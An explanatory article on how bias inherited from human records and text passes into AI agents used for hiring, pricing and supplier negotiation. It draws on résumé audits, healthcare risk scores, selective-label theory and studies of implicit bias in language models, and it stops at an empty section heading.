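# How inherited bias in training data affects AI agents used for pricing, screening and contract negotiation

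## What does it mean for an AI agent to inherit a bias?

An AI agent is a software system that makes decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf, such as rejecting a job applicant or making an offer to a supplier. Developers build these agents on models that learned from human records and writing, which contain the prejudices and mistakes of the people who produced them. An inherited bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs that comes from the human judgements or descriptions in that material.

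The word "bias" has two senses here. Group bias means treating people differently when they are alike in every relevant respect but differ in race, gender, age or a similar trait. Cognitive bias means a systematic error of judgement, which need not involve a social group. A standard example is anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later estimates towards it, so a seller who hears a very low opening bid may settle for less than the goods would fetch elsewhere. A model can pick up either kind from people, but the two usually harm different parties. A hiring agent that marks down applicants of one race harms those applicants, while a purchasing agent swayed by a high opening price causes the firm that deployed it to overpay.

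### Agents already at work

LinkedIn sells recruiters an agent called Hiring Assistant. Recruiters upload a job description and the hiring manager's notes, and the agent turns these into a list of qualifications and builds a pool of candidates from LinkedIn profiles, according to SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff. Fortune (2025) named Siemens, Verizon and SAP among the early customers and reported that LinkedIn expected people to go on overseeing the tool. DeRose (2025) reported in the trade publication HR Brew that, by LinkedIn's own figures, early users reviewed 62% fewer profiles than before. This limits their oversight, because a recruiter can easily overrule the agent about a candidate on the shortlist but much less easily about one who never reached it.

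*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a pricing agent that haggles for sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's online flea market in China. A language model first reads the chat and works out the buyer's offer, turning "20% off" into a sum of money. It then picks a move, such as accepting, refusing or countering. For a counter-offer, a simple formula draws a price at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price, and the language model writes a message around that number. Thousands of individual sellers have tried the agent.

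The best-known case in contract negotiation is Walmart's. About a fifth of its more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because paying a person to negotiate would have cost more than it could gain. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) describes how Walmart gave those negotiations to a chatbot made by Pactum, a start-up that already had Walmart as a customer when Fortune profiled it in 2021. By July 2025, Walmart's AI was agreeing replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study from August 2026, reports that the deployment covers thousands of suppliers. According to Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, the customer's team sets the strategy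 and limits, and the software negotiates within them.

### How the models learn, and what makes one an agent

A scoring model predicts one outcome from past cases. Suppose an employer has records of ten thousand former applicants. Each record lists features, such as years of experience, and a label for the outcome, either "hired" or "not hired". Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model estimates the probability that a person with those features would have been labeled "hired". It is therefore predicting past managers' decisions rather than how well the applicant would do the job, which the records may not show.

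*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes two phases in which a language model learns from text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from a large amount of fairly raw text, such as books and web pages. It then produces whatever would be likely to appear in such text, good or bad. Post-training changes this behaviour. Developers first train the model on prompts with preferred answers. A second program then grades the model's outputs, and further training makes poorly graded answers less likely. The grading program may have learned from human ratings, or it may be another language model.

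Riedl and Desai note that the field has no single agreed use of the word "agent", and they define it as an artificial entity that pursues an objective by changing the state of its environment. It works in a loop, for example by sending an offer, reading the reply, and choosing the next offer based on that reply. A model that only produces text cannot reject an applicant itself. A person has to interpret its output and act on it, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. An agent acts without that step, as in Riedl and Desai's example of a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

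In the law of agency, the person or firm an agent acts for is called its principal. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) point out in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that commercial bargaining agents usually bargain for a company or a seller, which receives whatever they win. So an agent can serve its principal well and still treat the people on the other side unequally.

### The paired audit

Unequal treatment is hard to prove from ordinary records. An employer who interviews fewer Black applicants may have seen a difference between the candidates that a researcher cannot see. A paired audit avoids this problem by submitting cases that differ only in a signal of identity and comparing the decisions.

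The model for most such tests is a field experiment by two economists, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They took distinctively White and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, and asked people in public places in Chicago whether the names really suggested a race. Most employers received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and chance decided which one in each pair carried a Black name. Across the whole experiment, then, the same résumé went out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's. (A tester who audits a language model has it easier, and can submit the very same file twice with only the name changed.)

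Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. This gap is large relative to the overall callback rate: the rate for White names was 50% higher than the rate for Black names. An applicant with a White name had to send about ten résumés to get one call, while an applicant with a Black name had to send about fifteen. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that having a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

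The same gap in percentage points can correspond to very different ratios. If an agent advanced 83.2% of one group and 80% of another, the gap would again be 3.2 points, but the ratio would be only 1.04. (The second group would still be rejected 19% more often.) Similar ratios can also produce different gaps. In the experiment, the ratio of callback rates was about 1.5 in both cities, but the gap was 3.87 points in Boston (11.63% versus 7.76%) and 2.66 points in Chicago (8.06% versus 5.40%). Boston's gap was larger because its employers called back a larger share of both groups, so comparing points alone would make them look considerably more biased than Chicago's.

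Five employers in six called nobody, so the average difference in callbacks comes entirely from the rest. Of the 220 advertisements that produced any callback, 111 favoured the White names, 46 favoured the Black names and 63 treated the two alike. Some of the uneven results in both directions must be luck, so a single rejected résumé with the name Lakisha doesn't prove bias. Each set of names went out on 2,435 résumés, which put the sampling error of the gap at about 0.8 percentage points. With a hundred résumés in each group, it would have been nearly four points, larger than the gap.

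Later studies that use this design share its limits. It measures interview callbacks, so it cannot estimate lost jobs or wages. It also uses names as an imperfect proxy for race. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black applicants have names that don't indicate their race. Names might also suggest social class, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callback rates and the education of mothers who had chosen each name.

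### Unfair, inaccurate, or both

A decision can be accurate and still be unfair. An employer with one interview slot and two equally good résumés might pick Emily over Lakisha because of their names. Emily can do the job, so the employer hasn't misjudged her and loses nothing, but Lakisha has lost an interview because of her race.

Automated interviews show the opposite case. In a University of Georgia article, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, Melancon (2026) describes a study that found AI interviewers cannot tell when candidates exaggerate. A firm that relies on an AI interviewer will therefore sometimes choose a boastful candidate over a better, more modest one. If people in every group exaggerate equally, the firm makes worse hires but no group is harmed more than another.

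The two failings often occur together. In the résumé experiment, better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The stronger résumés with Black names therefore drew fewer calls than the weaker ones with White names, which is unfair to the applicants and a poor way to find staff.

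Discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more, without sufficient justification. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned home addresses at random, and an address in a wealthier, better-educated or Whiter neighbourhood raised the chance of a callback. A model that copied this preference would give two applicants from the same street the same score, whatever their race. But it would reject Black applicants more often wherever they are more likely to live in poorer districts. The neighbourhood would be a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected trait.

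A paired audit that swaps names would miss this, since both copies of the résumé carry the same address. To find a disparate impact, someone has to compare outcomes across the real pool of applicants and ask whether the rule is justified well enough. Applicants have brought a disparate impact claim over screening software in the American case Mobley v. Workday.

### Where a tilt can enter

Bias can enter an agent's decisions through the training data, post-training, or the instructions and context the agent receives when it is used. Strictly speaking, only bias from the training data is inherited. The model can learn it from past decisions or human text even if nobody chose or noticed it.

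In post-training, developers select the example answers and decide what the graders should reward. Riedl and Desai list avoiding discriminatory output among the usual aims. The process can reduce a bias left by pretraining, but it can also overshoot and produce a bias in the opposite direction. Recent audits of hiring models have found gaps in both directions. Human raters blur the line between inherited bias and bias introduced in post-training, because they bring their own prejudices to the grading. The distinction is still useful because a developer can rewrite grading instructions far more easily than the written record of a society.

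Bias may come from the principal when the agent is used. If a hiring manager's notes ask for "a recent graduate", an agent that turns notes into qualifications will screen out older applicants, even if the underlying model is unbiased. FishBargain's developers used language models to extract common selling tactics from real negotiations, such as creating urgency by warning that an item may soon sell out. At each turn, the system picks one tactic at random and adds it to the model's instructions. These tactics originated in human negotiations, but they reach the buyer through the prompt, not through anything the model learned in training. Likewise, if low offers from buyers lower the agent's counter-offers, the cause is the pricing formula.

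An audit of a finished agent measures the combined effect of all these influences. Anyone with access to the agent's prompt can isolate the effect of the instructions by varying them while keeping the model fixed. To isolate the effect of post-training, a tester must run the same pairs through the version of the model from before that stage, which companies seldom release for their commercial models.

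## How does bias pass from past decisions into a scoring model?

A scoring model learns to match its labels, whether they reflect merit or prejudice. In an invented example, an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 500 people in each group were qualified for the job. The managers hired 80% of the qualified people in group A but only 60% of those in group B, along with 10% of the unqualified people in each group. In total, they hired 450 people from group A and 350 from group B.

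### Biased labels

The employer trains a model to predict the label "hired" from whether an applicant is qualified and which group they belong to. The best prediction for each kind of applicant is the share of them that the managers hired. So the model gives qualified people in group A a score of 0.8, qualified people in group B 0.6, and everyone else 0.1. When 2,000 new applicants arrive in the same mix as before, the employer fills 500 interview places from the top of the ranking, and all of them go to people in group A.

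Of the 700 qualified people the biased managers hired, 300 came from group B. The model selects no one from group B, because it ranks people by score, and even a small difference in scores puts all the qualified people in group A ahead of those in group B. If the managers had hired 61% of the qualified people in group A and 60% in group B, group A would still have taken every place. Real models use many more features, which spread out the scores within each group, so a cut-off rarely separates the groups completely.

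The employer wouldn't detect this bias with an accuracy test. Such a test usually holds back some of the old records and measures how well the model predicts them. Those records contain the same managers' decisions, so a model that marks down group B scores higher than one that doesn't.

In an early case, a British medical school used a computer program to sort applications. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the school trained the program on admission files from earlier years, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) instead reports that an employee deliberately entered negative weightings for "female" and "non-Caucasian" so that the program's decisions would resemble the old ones. In both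 accounts, the program had to penalize these applicants to copy the selectors closely, and it makes little difference to the applicants whether a programmer or a learning procedure set the penalty.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of biased labels by adding bias on purpose. They took seven standard datasets, changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identified. In data on American incomes, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points with the original labels. It rose to 21 points after they flipped a fifth of the women's positive labels, and to 55 after they flipped all of them. For chest X-rays, the gap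 rose from 1 point to 9 and then 48. But in two datasets, on reoffending and on employment, even flipping all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels produced no statistically significant change.

### Proxies

Suppose the employer in the example deletes the group from its records but keeps each applicant's neighbourhood. In this city, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, and everyone else lives in the south. The qualified applicants in the north are therefore 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. The managers hired 80% of those from group A and 60% of those from group B, or 380 of the 500, a hiring rate of 0.76. In the south, where the group numbers are reversed, the rate is 0.64. A model trained on these records without the group still ranks every qualified northerner above every qualified southerner, so 400 of the 500 places go to group A and 100 to group B.

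If the employer also deletes the neighbourhood, every qualified applicant gets the same score, 0.7. Tie-breaking then decides who gets the places, and each group can expect about 250. The labels are as biased as before, but no remaining feature connects the bias to group B, so it lowers the scores of qualified applicants in both groups equally and doesn't change their ranking.

How well the other features reveal a person's protected trait explains the two odd datasets. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the trait from those features, and measured how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The model scored above 0.9 on the income and X-ray data, but below 0.7 on the reoffending and employment data. When they removed the most revealing features one at a time, the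 flipped labels did less harm.

Deleting one suspicious column is seldom enough, because proxies can be hard to recognise and can work in combination. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) mentions an audit of a résumé-screening model in which the two most favoured features were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Neither is a protected trait, but both are much more common among some groups than others.

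Developers also have a reason to keep proxies, because they improve the model's fit. Adding the neighbourhood back makes the employer's model better at predicting "hired", but it also moves 150 places from group B to group A. The same conflict arises in medical risk scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions the common practice of giving a model every available input. More inputs help the model predict the label, but when the label is biased, they can move its predictions further from what users want to know.

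### A badly chosen label

Bias can also enter through a label that is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Suppose the employer's model predicts first-year sales instead of whether an applicant would be hired. If the firm tends to send people from group A to richer sales territories, the model will still rank group A higher, even though the sales figures are accurate.

The best-documented case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost in the coming year. The developer used cost as a stand-in for medical need. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less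 access to care, so their treatment cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the model's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The model did not use race, and it was fair by the measure its developer had chosen, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate Black patients' needs.

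A simulation of fairer selection replaced healthier White patients just above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the label as the cause by training three new models on the same patients with the same method and changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in accuracy. For instance, the highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model.

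Doctors decided whether to enroll patients who scored high but below the automatic threshold, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them by predicted illness would have given 26.9%. The developer confirmed the bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. In a joint trial, training the model on a label that combined health with cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

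*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 follow-up on the same problem, suggests that finding a biased label need not take much data. The researchers used 1,024 records, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of the three labels. The comparison was possible because the data already included better measures of need. An employer that records only whether applicants were hired has no other label to compare.

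### Unrepresentative samples

A shortage of data about a minority, which people often blame for biased models, makes scores for that group less reliable but does not by itself consistently lower them. In the example, suppose the old records included only 50 people from group B, of whom 25 were qualified. The model would still estimate the hiring rate for qualified members of group B at about 0.6, but with a typical error of ten percentage points in either direction. If the managers had treated the groups alike, that error could as easily have helped group B as harmed it. The lower reliability matters most when a feature means something different for the group's members, such as a qualification from a foreign university.

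Ceccon and colleagues found that having too few examples of a disadvantaged group mattered less than the fairness literature usually assumes. Removing 80% of the group from the training data barely changed the recognition gap. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap for women in the income data, from 8 points to 21, and in the X-ray data, by 5 points. However, it narrowed the gap when they divided the income data by marital status. When a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, the group did slightly better in most datasets if it was left out of training, although most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

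The same happens in the worked example. A model trained only on group A's records, without group as a feature, gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.8 wherever they live, so it treats both groups equally. This depends on "qualified" meaning the same thing in both groups, but it shows why collecting more records about a group can be harmful if those records have biased labels.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the most famous example of a lopsided sample. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five unnamed people familiar with it. In 2014 a team began building software to rate candidates from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, for different jobs and places, on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. By 2015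 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

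Dastin attributes the problem to the large majority of men among the applicants, but this may be only part of the explanation. That majority would be enough on its own if the models scored people by their resemblance to past applicants. But if the label was "hired" and Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, the word "women's" would have predicted nothing, however few women applied. Dastin does not say what the label was, so the case fits either a skewed sample or biased hiring decisions.

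### Outcomes known only for the people accepted

An employer could avoid copying its managers' past decisions by training a model to predict job performance, but it only knows how well the people it hired perform. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives two similar examples. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it grants bail. This is called the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have labels, even when all those labels are correct.

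Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out* that biased selection can produce a model that favours the group the selection was biased against. In a changed version of the example, ability runs evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The managers can judge ability well but don't record it. They hire anyone from group A with an ability of at least 50, but require at least 60 from group B. Their hires then average 75 in group A and 80 in group B. A model that learns job performance from these employees will predict 75 for a new applicant from group A and 80 for one from group B.

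The proof divides the model's prediction into two parts. The first is the average performance of everyone with the same recorded features, which is 50 for both groups here. The second is the average unrecorded advantage of those who cleared the managers' bar, which is 25 for group A and 30 for group B. A higher bar raises only the second part. If the managers had required 90 from group B, the model would have predicted 95 for that group. If they had instead favoured group B with a bar of 40, its employees would have averaged 70, and the model would have ranked the group below A.

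None of these predictions is accurate for new applicants, whose ability averages 50 in both groups. The harsher the managers were, the more the model overestimates group B. Rambachan and Roth therefore distinguish between a model's statistical error and which group it favours, and their result concerns the second.

The reversal disappears if the employer makes a small change to what the model predicts. The table uses the bars of 50 and 60.

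| What the model predicts | Records it learns from | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | People hired | 75 | 80 |
| Being hired | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Job performance, counting everyone not hired as 0 | All applicants | 37.5 | 32 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. A developer who fills the gaps in the records with zeros records every unknown outcome as a failure, which brings the managers' bias back in through the label. Rambachan and Roth note that some medical models use labels filled in this way, so a patient nobody tested counts as a patient without the disease.

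Whether a model inherits or reverses human bias depends mainly on where the bias enters. The model inherits bias in the labels, but it can reverse bias that affects only which people have labels. For that to happen, the managers must have used relevant knowledge that the records lack. If ability were in the records, the model could compare people of equal ability. If the managers' private impressions were worthless, the people who cleared a higher bar would be no better than the rest. The performance measure must also be fair. If supervisors rate employees from group B six points lower than they deserve, group B's 80 becomes 74 and group A is ahead again.

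The reversal can persist even when the records leave out the group. With the same two neighbourhoods as before, employees from the north average about 75.8 and those from the south about 78.8, so the model still favours group B. Rambachan and Roth show that when the proxy is imperfect, the reversal may or may not persist, depending on which members of the group the managers' bias keeps out.

They also tested their theory on New York police records of more than 350,000 street searches between 2008 and 2013. They simulated different degrees of racial bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated police became more biased against African Americans, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether the police would search someone placed more of them there. This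 confirms that the mathematics works on realistic data. It is weaker evidence about real police officers, because the simulated ones chose whom to search by a risk threshold, as the theory assumes.

Li and colleagues studied a real case in which a condition failed, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science from 2016 to 2019. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. The researchers trained a standard model on the applicants who got interviews, to predict who would be hired if interviewed. This setup resembles the first row of the table, so a reversal was possible if the recruiters had been biased. Instead, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters chose to interview but only 4.2% of those the model chose.

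The likely reason is that the recruiters had no useful private knowledge. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been picking out hidden talent, the applicants they chose should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The label "hired" may have added to the problem, because it records the judgement of the interviewers who came later. Both explanations are consistent with the theory, but together they limit how much it should reassure employers.

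Statistical corrections for missing outcomes also have limits. A common method gives extra weight to employees who resemble the rejected applicants, but it fails when managers never hired anyone of a certain kind, because there is nobody to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gets exact results only by assuming that unrecorded information did not affect selection and that every kind of person had some chance of acceptance. When decision-makers did use unrecorded information, it can give only a range of possible answers.

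The same gap affects any comparison between a model and the people it would replace. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for such a comparison come from the system the model is supposed to improve. For example, if the model would have hired someone the managers turned away, nobody knows whether hiring that person would have been the right decision.

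### Feedback

Once a model makes decisions, those decisions can become its next training data. In the first version of the example, with the neighbourhoods, the model interviewed every qualified applicant from the north and none from the south. If the employer retrains the model a year later using "interviewed" as the label, qualified northerners will score 1 and qualified southerners 0, compared with 0.76 and 0.64 when the model was trained on the managers' records. The gap grows from 0.12 to 1, although no person has become more prejudiced.

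*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines this process in models that classify images, label the roles of people and objects in pictures, and generate text. It finds that retraining a model on its own outputs can make it both more useful and more biased. The bias stays within limits if the outputs keep the same proportions as the data. This is more likely when a model samples from the possible answers than when it always gives the most likely one. An employer could imitate sampling with a lottery in which qualified applicants' chances were proportional to the original scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The 500 places would then split about 286 to 214, the same four-to-three ratio as the managers' hires, so the lottery would preserve the old bias without adding to it.

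A model that learns from job performance has a different weakness: later data can correct scores that were too high, but not scores that were too low, because performance is recorded only for people who are hired. In the reversal example, an employer who relied on the prediction of 80 would soon find that new employees from group B averaged 50, because managers were no longer screening for ability. The next model would then lower its estimate. If a group starts with a low score and gets no interviews, there is no performance data to correct that score.

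Li and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their standard model still selected few Black and Hispanic applicants, even though it received new data after each round on the people it had chosen and the company had actually interviewed. They then built a second model that scored each applicant at the high end of the plausible range. That range is wider for kinds of people the company has rarely interviewed, so this model gave them more chances. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews rose to 24.3%. The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 27% of this model's picks, compared with 32% of the standard model's and 10% of the recruiters'. The standard model had therefore passed over many applicants who would have been hired nearly as often as those it chose.

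Decisions can also change the applicants. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan and Baumann, 2023) distinguishes five loops by the part of the process that a decision alters: who applies, what those people are like, what their records show, how things turn out for them, or what the next model learns from. A qualified person from the south who gets no interview also gets no experience, and applies the next year with a weaker résumé. Others may stop applying. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises many prediction methods for treating outcomes as if they were independent of past decisions. After a few rounds, a low score for the southern applicant may be an accurate prediction, partly because earlier low scores kept that person from gaining experience.

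## How does bias pass from human text into a language model?

To predict the next word in pretraining, a language model has to learn which words people tend to use together, including when they write about men and women, or about Black and White people. Most of the text it is trained on contains no decisions about people, unlike the records used to train a scoring model, but the language model can still rate an applicant or suggest a salary.

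### From neighbouring words to associations

Word embeddings, an older technology, show the first step in simple form. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words near it. In an invented example, a collection of texts mentions four words equally often, and a program counts how often each appears near "office" and near "wedding".

| Word | Times near "office" | Times near "wedding" |
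|---|---|---|
| John | 60 | 20 |
| Amy | 30 | 50 |
| salary | 80 | 20 |
| home | 20 | 80 |

The program treats each row as an arrow and measures the angle between arrows. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. "John" and "salary" score 1.00, while "Amy" and "salary" score 0.71. This difference can arise even if no text mentions Amy's salary, as long as people write about Amy more often around weddings and about salaries more often around offices.

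Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this measure into a test. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, they calculate:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

With "salary" as A and "home" as B, John gets 1.00 − 0.54 = 0.46 and Amy gets 0.71 − 0.96 = −0.25. The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

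effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The researchers applied the test to a ready-made embedding with 300 numbers per word, built from 840 billion words of web text. They compared how closely eight male and eight female names were associated with career words such as "management" and family words such as "wedding". The effect size was 1.81 out of a maximum of 2, which is close to complete separation. Among names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the White names were closer to pleasant words than the Black names were, with an effect size of 1.50.

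Some of these associations are accurate. In the same embedding, occupation words that were more strongly associated with female words tended to name jobs with a larger share of women in the United States (a correlation of 0.90 across 50 occupations). Facts about who works as a nurse, stereotypes about who should, and a novelist's portrait of a bigot can all help a model predict the next word, and pretraining does not separate them. Even the facts can lead to unfair decisions, because the share of men in nursing is no evidence about whether a particular man is a good nurse.

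An embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers. A language model starts from similar lists but revises them at each layer to fit the surrounding text, so it represents "black" differently next to "coffee" than next to "neighbourhood". An association may therefore be strong in one prompt and missing from another.

### From an association to a decision

After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the only options are "yes" and "no", and the score for "yes" is higher by d, the formula is:

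P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an agent asks a model whether to interview an applicant, and the model's associations with the applicant's name lower d, the log-odds of "yes", by 0.3. For a borderline applicant, d might fall from 0.2 to −0.1, which cuts the probability of "yes" from 55% to 47.5%. For an outstanding applicant, d might fall from 4.0 to 3.7, which cuts the probability only from 98.2% to 97.6%. An agent that always takes the more likely answer would reject the borderline applicant because of the name but still interview the outstanding one. An audit that uses only excellent résumés could therefore easily miss the bias.

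Salary suggestions work in much the same way, except that the probability is spread over many figures. Suppose a model suggests $90,000, $100,000 or $110,000 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for a man, and 35%, 45% and 20% for a woman with the same record. The average suggestion is $100,000 for him and $98,500 for her. But the most likely suggestion is $100,000 for both, so a tester who collected only that one would find no gap.

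### Why a model can pass a direct question

Researchers can also directly read the probability a model assigns to an adjective. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this with tweets in African American English. They placed each tweet in a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities of words like "intelligent" with those for tweets in Standardised American English. In one set, they paired 2,019 tweets with translations that had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up".

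Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English. For three of the older models, the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also picked for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard form. When defendants were already guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used the standard form. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

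The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither produced the same results, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the findings. The trials deliberately gave the models little other evidence. A real case file contains more, and in a clear case the same association would affect the verdict much less.

The open and hidden tests probably gave different results because of what developers looked for. According to Hofmann and colleagues, developers filter overt racism out of the training data and use human feedback to train against it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat two dialects equally.

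Psychologists draw a similar distinction between explicit bias, which people state when asked, and implicit bias, which shows up only in indirect tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted those tasks for eight models that had been through post-training, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 did well on the usual direct tests, correctly answering "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question gave too little information to single anyone out.

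In the indirect test, the model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels after each. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven, five in science and mathematics. The bias score is the sum of the two stereotypical shares minus 1, which here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means the labels follow no pattern, and 1 means they follow the stereotype completely. GPT-4 scored 1 when it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on a list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

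Bai and colleagues then tested decisions. In one task, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The decisions were also biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word lists. For GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50% with a neutral word list, it would be about 73% with a completely stereotyped one. This link may be inflated, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list was in its context when it made the decision.

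GPT-4's answers were less biased when it judged one person at a time with a yes or a no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. So an agent that compares applicants with each other may show more bias than one that assesses each separately, even if both run on the same model.

Associations still affect the choices of newer models. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 personas per group, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. Across 20 of these situations that offered a formal channel, such as an online form, and an informal one, such as a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander personas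 chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas.

The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them by rewriting scenarios that showed no difference and trying again. Some of the cases may therefore be due to chance. The researchers also tested how the model acts as a member of a group, which is different from how it treats an applicant. The results are most relevant to personal agents, which have to guess what their principals would want.

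### What post-training changes

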